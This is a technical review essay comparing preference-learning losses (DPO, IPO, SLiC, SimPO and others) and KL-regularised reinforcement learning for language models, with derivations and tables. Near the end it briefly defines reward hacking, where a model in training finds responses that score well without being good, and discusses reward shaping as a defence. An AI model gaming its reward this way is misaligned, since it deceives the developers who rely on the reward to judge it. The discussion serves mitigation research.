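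The conflict between low calibration error and good deferral also occurs in language models without label smoothing. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes three models, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, that choose between options in a single pass. The largest had a higher ECE than the smallest but the lowest AURC of the three, at 2.5% compared with 3.4% for the smallest, and its AURC was still the best after correcting for its greater accuracy. When each model declined the fifth of hard decisions it was least confident about, the largest got 94.7% of the rest right and the smallest 92.5%. A developer choosing among these models by ECE alone could therefore pick one whose confidence is a worse guide to when it should defer.

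## Preference losses with infinite and finite targets

For a prompt with preferred response $A$ and rejected response $B$, DPO and IPO both act on the log-ratio margin:

$$\rho=\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

DPO minimises the logistic loss $-\ln\sigma(\beta\rho)$, and IPO minimises the squared distance between $\rho$ and a fixed number. A large $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, should keep the model near the reference model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued that a large $\beta$ fails to do this in DPO on typical data, and they proposed IPO to fix the problem.

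### The argument against DPO

Most preference pairs carry only one label. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the vast majority of datasets either use a single rater or publish only the aggregated choice. Suppose 80% of people would prefer A to B. A single rater will probably choose A, and the dataset then records a preference of 100%. Even three raters would all agree about half the time.

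Under the Bradley-Terry model, only an infinite reward gap fits a recorded preference of 100%, because the sigmoid never reaches 1. Raising the preference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the required gap, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

Finally, the policy (the model's distribution over responses) that best trades reward against the KL penalty satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

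If the reward gap is infinite, B gets probability 0 for every finite $\beta$, so the penalty has no effect on the optimum when the labels look most certain. With a true preference share $p$, the exponential equals $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$. At $p=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, this multiplies the odds of A over B by about a million, so DPO can change a model greatly even when the dataset records the disagreement correctly.

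The algebra is right, but it describes the optimum for one pair considered alone. In a real model all pairs share weights, and training usually stops long before convergence. Chen, Malladi and colleagues also distinguish truly unanimous preferences from those that only look unanimous because one person labelled the pair. An infinite ratio is the correct DPO optimum for a truly unanimous preference, but a pair with a single label needs a better estimate of $p$.

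The same problem should affect reinforcement learning from human feedback, because its reward model learns from the same labels with the same logistic loss. Azar and colleagues suggest that it doesn't show up in ordinary practice because developers regularise the reward model. The model then underfits the labels and gives finite rewards, so the KL penalty keeps working. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

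Tang and colleagues proved a more general equivalence. For each loss in their family, the policy that minimises the loss directly is also the best KL-penalised policy for a reward model fitted with that loss. A developer could therefore put a finite target in the reward model instead of in the policy's loss. (Bounding the reward itself is a different measure, and it doesn't automatically bound the policy.)

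### Deriving IPO's target

Azar and colleagues keep the KL penalty but replace the Bradley-Terry reward with a quantity that can't become infinite. For a response $y$, let $g(y)$ be its average win rate, meaning the probability that a rater prefers it to a response drawn at random from the responses under comparison. IPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[g(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

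The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{g(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Its log-ratio margin between A and B is therefore $(g(A)-g(B))/\beta$.

Suppose A and B are the only responses and the random opponent is equally likely to be either. Half the time a response meets itself, which counts as a win rate of 0.5. Then $g(A)=\frac14+\frac p2$ and $g(B)=\frac14+\frac{1-p}{2}$, so the two optima are

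$$\rho^*_{\text{DPO}}=\frac1\beta\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \rho^*_{\text{IPO}}=\frac{p-0.5}{\beta}$$

The table gives both at $\beta=0.1$, with the resulting probability of A if the reference model gave A and B equal probabilities.

| Share preferring A | DPO margin | Probability of A | IPO margin | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 0.999999 | 3 | 0.95 |
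| 0.99 | 46 | almost exactly 1 | 4.9 | 0.993 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 5 | 0.993 |

IPO's margin is finite, but the resulting probability still isn't the share of raters who prefer A. We can recover that share from the optimal margin $\rho$, as $\sigma(\beta\rho)$ for DPO and $0.5+\beta\rho$ for IPO. The model's probabilities also depend on the reference model and $\beta$. With equal reference probabilities, DPO's optimum matches the raters' share only at $\beta=1$.

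A dataset contains individual choices, not win rates, so Azar and colleagues derived a loss that needs only the choices. Each labelled pair enters twice, once in each order. In one order A wins and the target for $\rho$ is $1/\beta$, and in the other B loses and the target is 0. The average of the two squared errors is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\rho-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2+\rho^2\Big]=\Big(\rho-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\tfrac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

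The last term is constant, so training minimises $\big(\rho-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. At $\beta=0.1$, a label for A pulls the margin towards 5 and a label for B pulls it towards −5. If 80% of the labels favour A, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 3, as in the table. Published values of $\beta$ aren't directly comparable, because Tang and colleagues scale IPO so that its target is $1/\beta$, twice the target here.

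With more than two responses, the optimum also depends on which ones the raters compare. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B always beats C. If all three are equally likely as opponents, and a response counts as winning half the time against itself, B has an average win rate of 63% and A only 57%, so IPO favours B even though A beats both other responses. If C is the opponent 10% of the time and A and B are each the opponent 45% of the time, IPO favours A. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that whenever one response beats every other, some way of sampling responses ranks it first, but no single way does so for every set of preferences.

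### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on bandit problems, in which a model chooses from a short list of answers without reading or writing any text. In their main example, the data contain one comparison for each pair of three answers: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. They trained for 18,000 steps from ten random starts. DPO moved all the probability to a at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference as $\beta$ increased.

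At IPO's optimum for this example, the three answers have probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 when $\beta=1$, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 when $\beta=0.1$. In the second case, the margins are 3.3 for a over b, 3.3 for b over c, and 6.7 for a over c. They can't all equal the target of 5, because the third is the sum of the other two. So although IPO's target applies to each pair's loss, a particular margin can still exceed it.

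Azar and colleagues also report that DPO removes an answer that never wins, while IPO lowers its probability by an amount that depends on $\beta$. This matters for language models because most possible responses appear in the data rarely or never. However, the dataset printed for this experiment contains only two opposite comparisons between a and b. Neither loss acts on c, the answer that never wins, so those data can't produce the reported result. The claim holds if c appears in the data and loses.

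In another example with four answers, they report that DPO chose an answer that beat one rival 99% of the time, while IPO chose the answer that beat every rival 75% of the time. The two losses' optima don't explain this difference. If raters compare all pairs equally often, DPO's optimum ranks answers by average win rate, as IPO's does, so both put the same answer first. The bandit experiments are good evidence that IPO's target controls how concentrated the policy becomes, but weaker evidence that IPO picks better answers.

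### Where other preference losses stop

Several other preference losses involve margins, caps or noisy labels, but only some have a finite target. The table assumes that $\beta=0.1$ and that every label favours A.

| Loss | Best margin | Type |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | unbounded target |
| IPO, as Azar and colleagues scale it | 5 | two-sided target |
| SLiC, as Tang and colleagues write it | 10 or more | one-sided cap |
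| DPO with smoothed labels, flip rate 0.1 | 22 | two-sided target |
| Noise-corrected DPO | infinite | unbounded target |
| SimPO | infinite | unbounded target |

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss, which is $\max(0,1-\beta\rho)$ in this notation. At $\beta=0.1$, a pair's loss is zero once its margin $\rho$ reaches 10. The original method also includes a supervised loss. Its later version for human feedback compares log-probabilities without a reference model, so margins in that version are not directly comparable with those in DPO.

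#### Two opposite treatments of noisy labels

Smoothed DPO assumes that a label might be wrong with some probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate. It gives the recorded preference a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and the opposite preference a weight of $\varepsilon$:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(\beta\rho)-\varepsilon\ln\sigma(-\beta\rho)$$

On consistent labels, this loss is smallest when $\sigma(\beta\rho)=1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the best margin is $10\ln 9$, or about 22. This is the two-candidate version of label smoothing, and it shares the limitation of smoothing every pair by the same amount. A confidence-aware version called CALS varies the smoothing instead. If one pair had a flip rate of 0.3 and another a rate of 0.01, their target margins at the same $\beta$ would be about 8.5 and 46.

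The noise-corrected DPO of Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) starts from the same suspicion but moves the target the other way. It treats the recorded labels as a corrupted version of the true ones and tries to undo the corruption. The loss is

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(\beta\rho)+\varepsilon\ln\sigma(-\beta\rho)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The correction is unbiased in the sense that, if noise flips 10% of the labels at random, the average of this loss over the flips equals the ordinary DPO loss on the clean labels. A recorded share of 80% for A then implies a true share of 87.5%, which raises the best margin from 13.9 to 19.5. If the recorded share is 90%, the implied true share is 100% and the best margin is infinite.

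On a pair whose recorded labels all favour A, the correction implies a share of 112.5%, so the loss has no lower bound. As the margin grows, DPO's push fades to zero, but the corrected loss's push levels off at an eighth of DPO's maximum. A developer who adopted this method to limit margins would instead increase them on single-label data.

#### Targets that only shift the curve

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) has no reference model. Its score is $\beta$ times a response's average log-probability per token, and its margin $m$ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Deng, Feng and Lei (2026), in *AMaPO*, write its loss as

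$$-\ln\sigma(m-C)$$

where $C$ is a positive constant that SimPO's developers call a target reward margin. Despite the name, training doesn't stop there. At $m=C$ the loss still has half its maximum slope, and the slope never reaches zero. The constant moves the logistic curve to the right, so SimPO pushes harder at every margin than it would with $C=0$.

The shift matters even when labels conflict. If 80% of labels favour A, setting $C=1$ raises the optimal margin from 1.39 to 2.15, which would correspond to 90% agreement. SimPO's target margin therefore makes the optimum overstate the raters' agreement, unless the developer corrects for the shift when converting the margin to a probability.

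Some methods let the required margin vary between pairs. A developer who has a trusted reward model might require a wider margin where its scores differ more. Subtracting the reward gap inside a logistic loss only shifts the curve, as in SimPO, and leaves the target infinite. Matching the gap with a squared loss gives a finite target. For example, the KL formula implies that a reward gap of 1 at $\beta=0.1$ should produce a log-ratio margin of 10. This method depends on the reward model's scale being right, whereas IPO needs only the labels. Another approach caps DPO's margin at a level that depends on the model's entropy.

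AMaPO (adaptive margin-attached preference optimisation) changes the shift according to how a pair compares with the rest of its training batch. Deng and colleagues argue that DPO and SimPO both spend too much effort on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. DPO can also give too weak a push to pairs that it ranks wrongly. If the batch's margins have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the basic shift for a pair with margin $m$ is

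$$\max\left(\frac{\mu-m}{s}\,\mu,\;0\right)$$

Suppose the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. A pair with a margin of −1 gets a shift of 6, which makes its push almost as strong as the loss allows. A pair with a margin of 3 gets no shift, so its push is 0.05 instead of the 0.12 it would have in SimPO with $C=1$. Deng and colleagues also scale the shift to emphasise hard pairs, and they report better ranking accuracy and downstream benchmark results. But with a shift of zero, the loss is the ordinary logistic loss, so AMaPO slows the growth of large margins without setting a finite limit on them.

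### Comparisons on language models

Tang and colleagues compared all six losses from their family on a text-summarisation task. They trained each model for 20,000 steps at many values of $\beta$ and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. For every loss, the judged quality rose and then fell as the model's KL divergence from its starting point increased. The peaks were similarly high and occurred at similar divergences. In a separate test, another language model judged 2,000 summaries, and the losses again performed about equally well when each had a suitable $\beta$.

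In the first test, the best $\beta$ was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others. At large values of $\beta$, those two losses also kept the model closer to the reference than the others did at the same $\beta$. Comparing losses at one shared $\beta$ can therefore make a difference in tuning look like an advantage of the loss.

Tang and colleagues explain part of the similarity by approximating a smooth loss $f$ near the start of training, where $\rho$ is close to zero:

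$$f(\beta\rho)\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\rho+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2$$

The second term raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the third penalises large changes. The approximation is smallest at $\rho=2/\beta$ for DPO's logistic loss and at $\rho=1/\beta$ for the squared loss in their scaling. Early in training, DPO therefore behaves much like a squared loss with half its $\beta$, although its true optimum may be infinitely far away. The difference between the losses appears only if training runs long enough to leave the region where the approximation holds.

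This is strong evidence against a general claim that finite-target losses produce better models. It doesn't show whether those models are better calibrated or more varied, because the experiments measured judged quality and KL divergence. They also covered only summarisation.

Finite targets don't prevent over-optimisation either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, IPO and SLiC at different KL divergences. With all three, quality deteriorated as the model moved too far from the reference, often before it finished one pass through the data. IPO and SLiC have finite optima, so an infinite optimum can't fully explain the deterioration.

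One reason is that these losses restrain the model only on the responses in the dataset. Tang and colleagues showed that the gradient of the KL penalty has the same form as the gradient of a squared penalty on log-ratios, but the KL version uses responses that the model currently generates instead of a fixed dataset. In their experiments, the two measures of drift moved together near the reference but became less closely related once the model moved far from it. A model can therefore have modest margins on its training pairs and still have changed a great deal on the text it now writes.

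#### How close DPO gets to its optimum

Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher plain log-probability than the rejected one. On a dataset with several raters per pair, the open models Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tülu-2-DPO-7B each ranked 42% of pairs correctly. If DPO had reached its optimum on perfect preference data, they would have ranked about 99% correctly at a typical $\beta$.

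They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO for five passes over a dataset of human preferences. When the validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had originally ranked wrongly. The training loss had fallen mainly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

These results weaken the claim that DPO drives the probability of every losing response to zero in practice. They also support a more modest argument for a finite target, since much of DPO's training went into widening gaps that were already on the correct side. A one-sided cap would stop each such example from pushing its own gap wider. The model might still not correct more of its mistakes, because the remaining pairs may be hard to learn.

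### Can a finite target be too small?

IPO gives every pair with unanimous labels the same target, which can leave the preferred response less likely than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −32. At $\beta=0.1$, IPO's target raises the preferred response's log-probability by 5 relative to the rejected one's. The rejected response is then still ahead by 3, which makes it about 20 times as likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues proved that this happens at zero IPO loss whenever the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the preferred one by more than $1/(2\beta)$. DPO's optimum is infinite, so moving towards it would eventually reverse the order.

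It's less clear that the order should always change. Preferred responses are often longer, so plain log-probability can rank a good long answer below a bad short one just because of length. Chen, Malladi and colleagues say they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was near its starting point, but further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

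A uniform target also doesn't account for how much better the preferred response is. The target margin is 5 both when a rater chooses a correct medical dose over a fatal one and when the rater chooses between two equally good greetings. If the greeting pair has only one label, IPO can't detect that the choice was nearly arbitrary. Lowering $\beta$ to give the medical pair a larger target also raises the target for the greeting pair.

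#### The case for margins as large as possible

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue for larger margins from learning theory. They begin with a weakness of DPO. A neural network may be able to give two near-synonymous responses only slightly different scores. The loss for the correct order is then almost the same as for the wrong order, so a small excess loss doesn't guarantee correct rankings. Their remedy is to require a margin $\gamma$ by replacing a loss $\Phi(m)$ with $\Phi(m-\gamma)$. For a loss that never rises with the margin, they show that

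$$\text{ranking error}\;\le\;\frac{\text{average of }\Phi(m-\gamma)}{\Phi(-\gamma)}$$

The denominator grows with $\gamma$, which seems to favour a large value. They conclude that $\gamma$ should be as large as stable optimisation allows, because a language model's logits have no fixed limit.

However, the conclusion depends on the goal. Ranking error counts margins of 0.1 and 100 as equally correct, so it does not penalise overconfidence or lost diversity. The argument also assumes that the model can spread its scores far enough to reach the required margin. The result that the penalty for a margin vanishes further assumes that the model can rank every pair correctly, which is impossible on new data when raters disagree and each pair has only one label.

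The numerator also changes with $\gamma$. For the logistic loss with $\beta=1$, a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 2 contributes 0.18 to the bound at $\gamma=0$ and 0.80 at $\gamma=10$. A wrongly ranked pair with a margin of −2 contributes 3.1 at $\gamma=0$ and 1.2 at $\gamma=10$. For any fixed model, the bound approaches 1 as $\gamma$ grows, whatever its ranking error. A large $\gamma$ therefore helps only if training widens the margins in response.

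Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that requiring a margin isn't always necessary. They measure accuracy by how often training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other response. If the model can represent any pattern of preferences, this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the excess logistic loss. An excess loss of 0.005 would limit the shortfall to ten percentage points, with no added margin. This is compatible with Mohri and Zhong's result because they restrict the model to smooth score functions.

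Mohri and Zhong's analysis doesn't favour DPO over finite targets either. They compare losses when a model can't reach the required margin, where the result depends on how steeply the loss rises for large violations. IPO's squared loss rises faster than DPO's logistic loss, and a cubed hinge loss, which is zero past its threshold, rises faster still. In an experiment with a required margin of 1, both finite-target losses beat DPO on the paper's own measure, final ranking accuracy: DPO reached 71.6%, IPO 94.5% and the cubed hinge 99.7%. (The main theorem doesn't formally cover IPO, whose loss rises again beyond its target.) But raters often disagree, so fitting 99.7% of preference labels isn't necessarily desirable.

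#### Margins that depend on similarity

Mohri and Zhong agree that one margin shouldn't apply to every pair. Their method, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), subtracts an amount proportional to the difference in meaning between the two responses:

$$-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\rho-\tau\,\Delta(A,B)\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is a distance between the responses, which a developer can compute from vectors that represent their meanings, and $\tau$ sets its weight. They trained Llama-3-8B on a large preference dataset. On the most ambiguous fifth of the test pairs, its ranking accuracy was 59% with DPO, 65% with SimPO and 70% with SA-DPO. For another model, an automatic judge preferred the SA-DPO responses to the DPO responses 58.5% of the time.

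Another of Mohri and Zhong's tests is harder to reconcile with their explanation. On 100 pairs of near-synonyms, DPO stalled at a margin of about 1.7, while SA-DPO reached 6.3. They take SA-DPO's lower final loss as a sign that it requires less separation on such pairs. But the amount SA-DPO subtracts is never negative, so it never requires less separation than plain DPO, and its final margin was nearly four times as large. A developer who wants a model to treat interchangeable answers alike would want a small margin on these pairs, and a squared loss with a target proportional to $\Delta$ would aim for one directly.

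### What a finite difference leaves free

IPO's target limits movement away from a particular reference model. But many developers train in rounds, collecting new preferences on the latest model's responses, and some also replace the reference model with the latest version. When they do, each round of IPO with two responses adds another $(p-0.5)/\beta$ to the total margin. At $p=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, each round adds 3, so after five rounds the margin relative to the original model is 15, more than DPO's optimum for a single round.

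Chen, He and colleagues proved that if developers fully replace the reference each round, IPO's policy eventually concentrates on one answer. This holds when raters' preferences follow a consistent order and get stronger as answers get further apart in that order. Keeping part of the original reference prevents complete collapse but may still leave the policy highly concentrated. If the new reference takes 90% of its log-ratio from the latest model and 10% from an original that favoured neither answer, the margin in the two-response example settles at 30.

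They simulated the process on 4,924 sets of preferences built from real ratings, each covering four responses. Stronger updates and more frequent use of the latest model as the reference both drove the final entropy towards zero. The analysis found similar behaviour for DPO. The simulations tracked probabilities over four answers and didn't train language models, but they show that a finite target in each round can't bound total drift if the reference moves too.

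#### Likelihood displacement

Even in a single round, a target for the difference between two log-probabilities doesn't fix either of them. Take a reference model that gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. All of these outcomes reach IPO's target of 5:

| Preferred response after training | Rejected response after training | Change, preferred | Change, rejected | Log-ratio margin |
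|---|---|---|---|---|
| −37 | −40 | +3 | −2 | 5 |
| −42 | −45 | −2 | −7 | 5 |
| −60 | −63 | −20 | −25 | 5 |

In the second and third rows, training has made the preferred response less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, because both responses lose probability, which has to go to other responses. Those may be better or worse than the original two, and the preference label gives no information about them.

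This can happen because the two responses share the model's weights. Suppose raising one weight slightly would increase the preferred response's log-probability by 1 unit and the rejected one's by 2. Lowering the weight by the same amount reduces them by 1 and 2, which widens the margin by 1. The loss falls even though both responses have become less likely. Similar responses are especially prone to this, because many changes that make one less likely also affect the other.

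An unbounded target makes part of the problem unavoidable. The preferred response's log-probability can't rise above 0, so in this example it can gain at most 40. Any margin beyond that has to come from lowering the rejected response's log-probability. A finite target removes the need for such extreme reductions. IPO's push disappears once the margin reaches 5, but IPO doesn't raise the preferred response's log-probability again if both have fallen along the way.

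*Cal-DPO* (2024), short for calibrated DPO, addresses this by also constraining the level of each response's log-ratio. It adds squared terms to the DPO loss that pull the preferred response's log-ratio towards a positive target and the rejected one's towards a negative target. Targets of +2.5 and −2.5, for instance, would keep the target difference at 5 but heavily penalise the last two rows of the table. The added terms also give the combined loss a finite optimum, because they grow faster than the logistic loss falls. "Calibrated" here refers to the scale of the log-ratios, not to whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

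## Reinforcement learning: why a bounded reward does not bound the policy

The preference losses in the previous section work on fixed pairs of responses, whereas reinforcement learning raises the average reward of responses that the model itself writes. Many of these rewards are bounded. For example, an automatic checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so no answer can score more than 1 however confident the model becomes. This bound on the reward does not keep the model's probabilities moderate.

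### Expected reward is linear in the probabilities

For a single prompt, training without a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$$

Moving 0.01 of probability from a response with reward 0 to one with reward 1 always adds 0.01 to the expected reward $J$, whether the better response started at probability 0.5 or 0.98. If the only answers are A, with reward 1, and B, with reward 0, then $J$ is the probability of A. In terms of the logit margin $m$ of A over B, $J=\sigma(m)$, which keeps rising towards 1 as $m$ grows. The gradient with respect to $m$ falls from 0.25 at $m=0$ to 0.000045 at $m=10$ but never reaches zero, so the target for the margin is unbounded even though the reward is bounded.

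The size of the reward gap affects only how fast the policy converges. If A earns 0.51 and B earns 0.50, the expected reward is $0.5+0.01\,p_A$, which is still highest at $p_A=1$. If the outcome is uncertain, with A right 70% of the time and B 30%, the best policy still always answers A because the expected reward is linear in $p_A$. Absolute error is an improper loss for the same reason.

When several answers share the highest reward, more than one policy is optimal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that with a 0-or-1 reward, every policy that produces only right answers scores exactly 1. A policy that always repeats one right answer therefore scores the same as one that varies among thousands. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states that any optimum puts all its probability on one response, but that's true only if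 a single response has the highest reward. If several responses tie, a policy that maximises expected reward can collapse onto one of them but doesn't have to.

### What a KL penalty does

Adding the KL penalty with strength $\beta$ gives the objective a unique optimum. By the formula from the previous section, the optimal log-ratio margin between two responses is

$$\rho^*=\frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}$$

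This is a two-sided target, because widening the margin beyond it adds more penalty than reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no optimal margin exceeds $1/\beta$, but $1/\beta$ can be large. The table shows the factor by which the optimum multiplies the odds of the better response.

| Reward difference | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | $3\times10^{43}$ |
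| 1 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 490 million | $2\times10^{434}$ |

If two answers start with equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ gives the better answer a probability of 73% and the worse one 27%. At $\beta=0.05$, the worse answer's probability falls to about two in a billion. Both optima are finite, but the second is practically the same as an infinite one.

The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the base model. Dymetman shows that with a 0-or-1 reward, the log-odds of a right answer rise by exactly $1/\beta$. To get 90% of answers right, a developer needs $\beta=0.23$ if the base model is right 10% of the time, and $\beta=0.45$ if it is right half the time. Some developers of reasoning models leave out the penalty, which removes the finite target.

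### Targets that are concentrated by design

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that a policy with little diversity is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. The reward, the reference model and the KL strength together define a target distribution. If that target puts nearly all its probability on one answer, better optimisation or more exploration will only bring the model closer to it.

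In one of their examples, the best answer has a reward of 1 and the second-best 0.75, but the reference model makes the second-best 6.7 times as likely. The two are equally likely in the target when $\beta=0.25/1.9$, or about 0.13, and both keep a substantial probability only in a narrow range around that value. At $\beta=0.15$ the second-best is slightly more likely. The best is 1.8 times as likely as the second-best at $\beta=0.10$, and ten billion times as likely at $\beta=0.01$.

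If two answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their ratio from the reference model, whatever the penalty weight $\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives one valid proof a probability of 0.09 and another 0.01. Training can make the model almost always right, but at the optimum the first proof is still nine times as common as the second. The objective preserves an existing imbalance but doesn't add to it, which is a milder fault than the paper's title suggests. Dymetman proves that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy for a 0-or-1 reward becomes the reference model restricted to its correct answers, which can be quite varied.

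GX-Chen and colleagues change the target by changing the reward. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), leaves responses below a quality threshold alone. Among those above it, the method picks the response $z$ that the reference model finds most likely and gives every other good response $y$ the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

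The extra term exactly cancels the higher probability that the reference model gives the more common proof. With $\beta=0.1$, the rarer proof would receive a reward of $1+0.1\ln 9$, or about 1.22, and the two proofs would be equally likely at the optimum.

In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. With the ordinary reward, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1. With MARA, many runs produced the two about equally often. In a test on creative questions, the best version of MARA gave 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for two standard algorithms. But a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning didn't improve, and stayed below the untrained model's score.

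### Collapse on the way to the optimum

In the 1-or-2 experiment, both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum should have kept the base model's ratio between them. Unless the base model already chose 1 almost every time, the runs collapsed further than this optimum.

One possible reason is that a real model can't represent every distribution. Dymetman argues that a language model can easily memorise one right answer but struggles to spread its probability over all right answers in the correct proportions. Suppose a base model is right 10% of the time, and one particular right answer has a probability of 0.001. Training could reach either of two policies. The first still gives varied answers and is right 99% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 2.2 from the base model. The second always gives that one answer, at a divergence of 6.9. The second gets 0.01 more reward, but its penalty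 is $4.7\beta$ larger. At $\beta=0.1$ the extra penalty is 0.47, so the varied policy scores much higher overall, but at $\beta=0.001$ it is only 0.0047, so the repetitive policy scores higher.

Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols that are correct when the first and last symbols match. The policy's choice of each symbol could depend only on the previous one, so it couldn't represent the ideal distribution. It put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences at $\beta=0.2$, and on just one at $\beta=0.1$. Policies of the same kind could have come much closer to the ideal distribution. Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. He also found collapse at small $\beta$ in a policy that could represent the ideal distribution, so limited capacity isn't the whole explanation.

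Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause in the updates themselves. Let the advantage $a_i$ be answer $i$'s reward minus the policy's current average reward. If training follows the gradient of expected reward with respect to the logits, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Each answer's advantage is multiplied by its probability, because the model learns from an answer only when it produces that answer. If two answers are equally good, the more common one therefore gets the larger update, and the gap between their probabilities widens.

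If two right answers start with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one with 0.2, the ratio between the right answers grows from 1.7 to about 3.7 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%. It reaches about 28 when the wrong answer is down to 0.01%, which takes roughly 80 times as long. Sinha and colleagues describe the divergence as exponential and inevitable, but with equal rewards it is slower than exponential, because the advantage of both right answers equals the probability of a wrong answer, which shrinks towards zero. The effect also depends on the optimiser, although they claim otherwise. Under the natural gradient, which corrects for the probability multiplier, equally rewarded answers would keep their ratio.

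They also state that the result holds regardless of KL regularisation. But a KL penalty changes the objective, and at the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues describe, the probabilities of equally rewarded answers have a stable ratio. The two papers are compatible if we read GX-Chen and colleagues as describing where training would finally settle, and the other paper as describing where it goes while the penalty is too weak to matter.

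Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by its probability, estimated from how often the answer appears among the sampled responses. The probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards. On a small two-dimensional grid with several equally good endpoints, this reduced the distance to the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

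To compare the targets, suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5:

| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| With KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| With KL penalty, $\beta=0.05$ | 0.83 | 0.17 | almost 0 |
| With KL penalty, $\beta=0.001$ | almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| MARA, threshold 0.9, $\beta=0.05$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | almost 0 |
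| Inverse probability scaling | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 |

Proportional targets suit tasks where bad answers earn nothing. If a reward model gave 0.1 to each of a thousand mediocre responses and 1 to each of two excellent ones, the excellent ones would together get only 2% of the probability.

### Bounding and saturating the reward

Reward models usually have no upper limit on their scores, and a model in training can find responses that score extremely well without being good. This is called reward hacking. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that is bounded, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their version, preference as reward (PAR), is

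$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for the new response and $r_{\text{ref}}$ its score for a response from the reference model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the predicted probability that a rater would prefer the new response.

They trained Gemma2-2B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that also trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a response will earn. In the first set of runs, they varied the KL strength and capped the raw reward at different levels. Raising the KL strength from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate, the share of comparisons in which another language model preferred the trained model's response to the supervised fine-tuned model's. Lowering the cap had a similar effect.

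They then compared ways of reshaping the reward. The win rates below, adjusted for response length, were measured on a standard set of instructions after one pass through the data.

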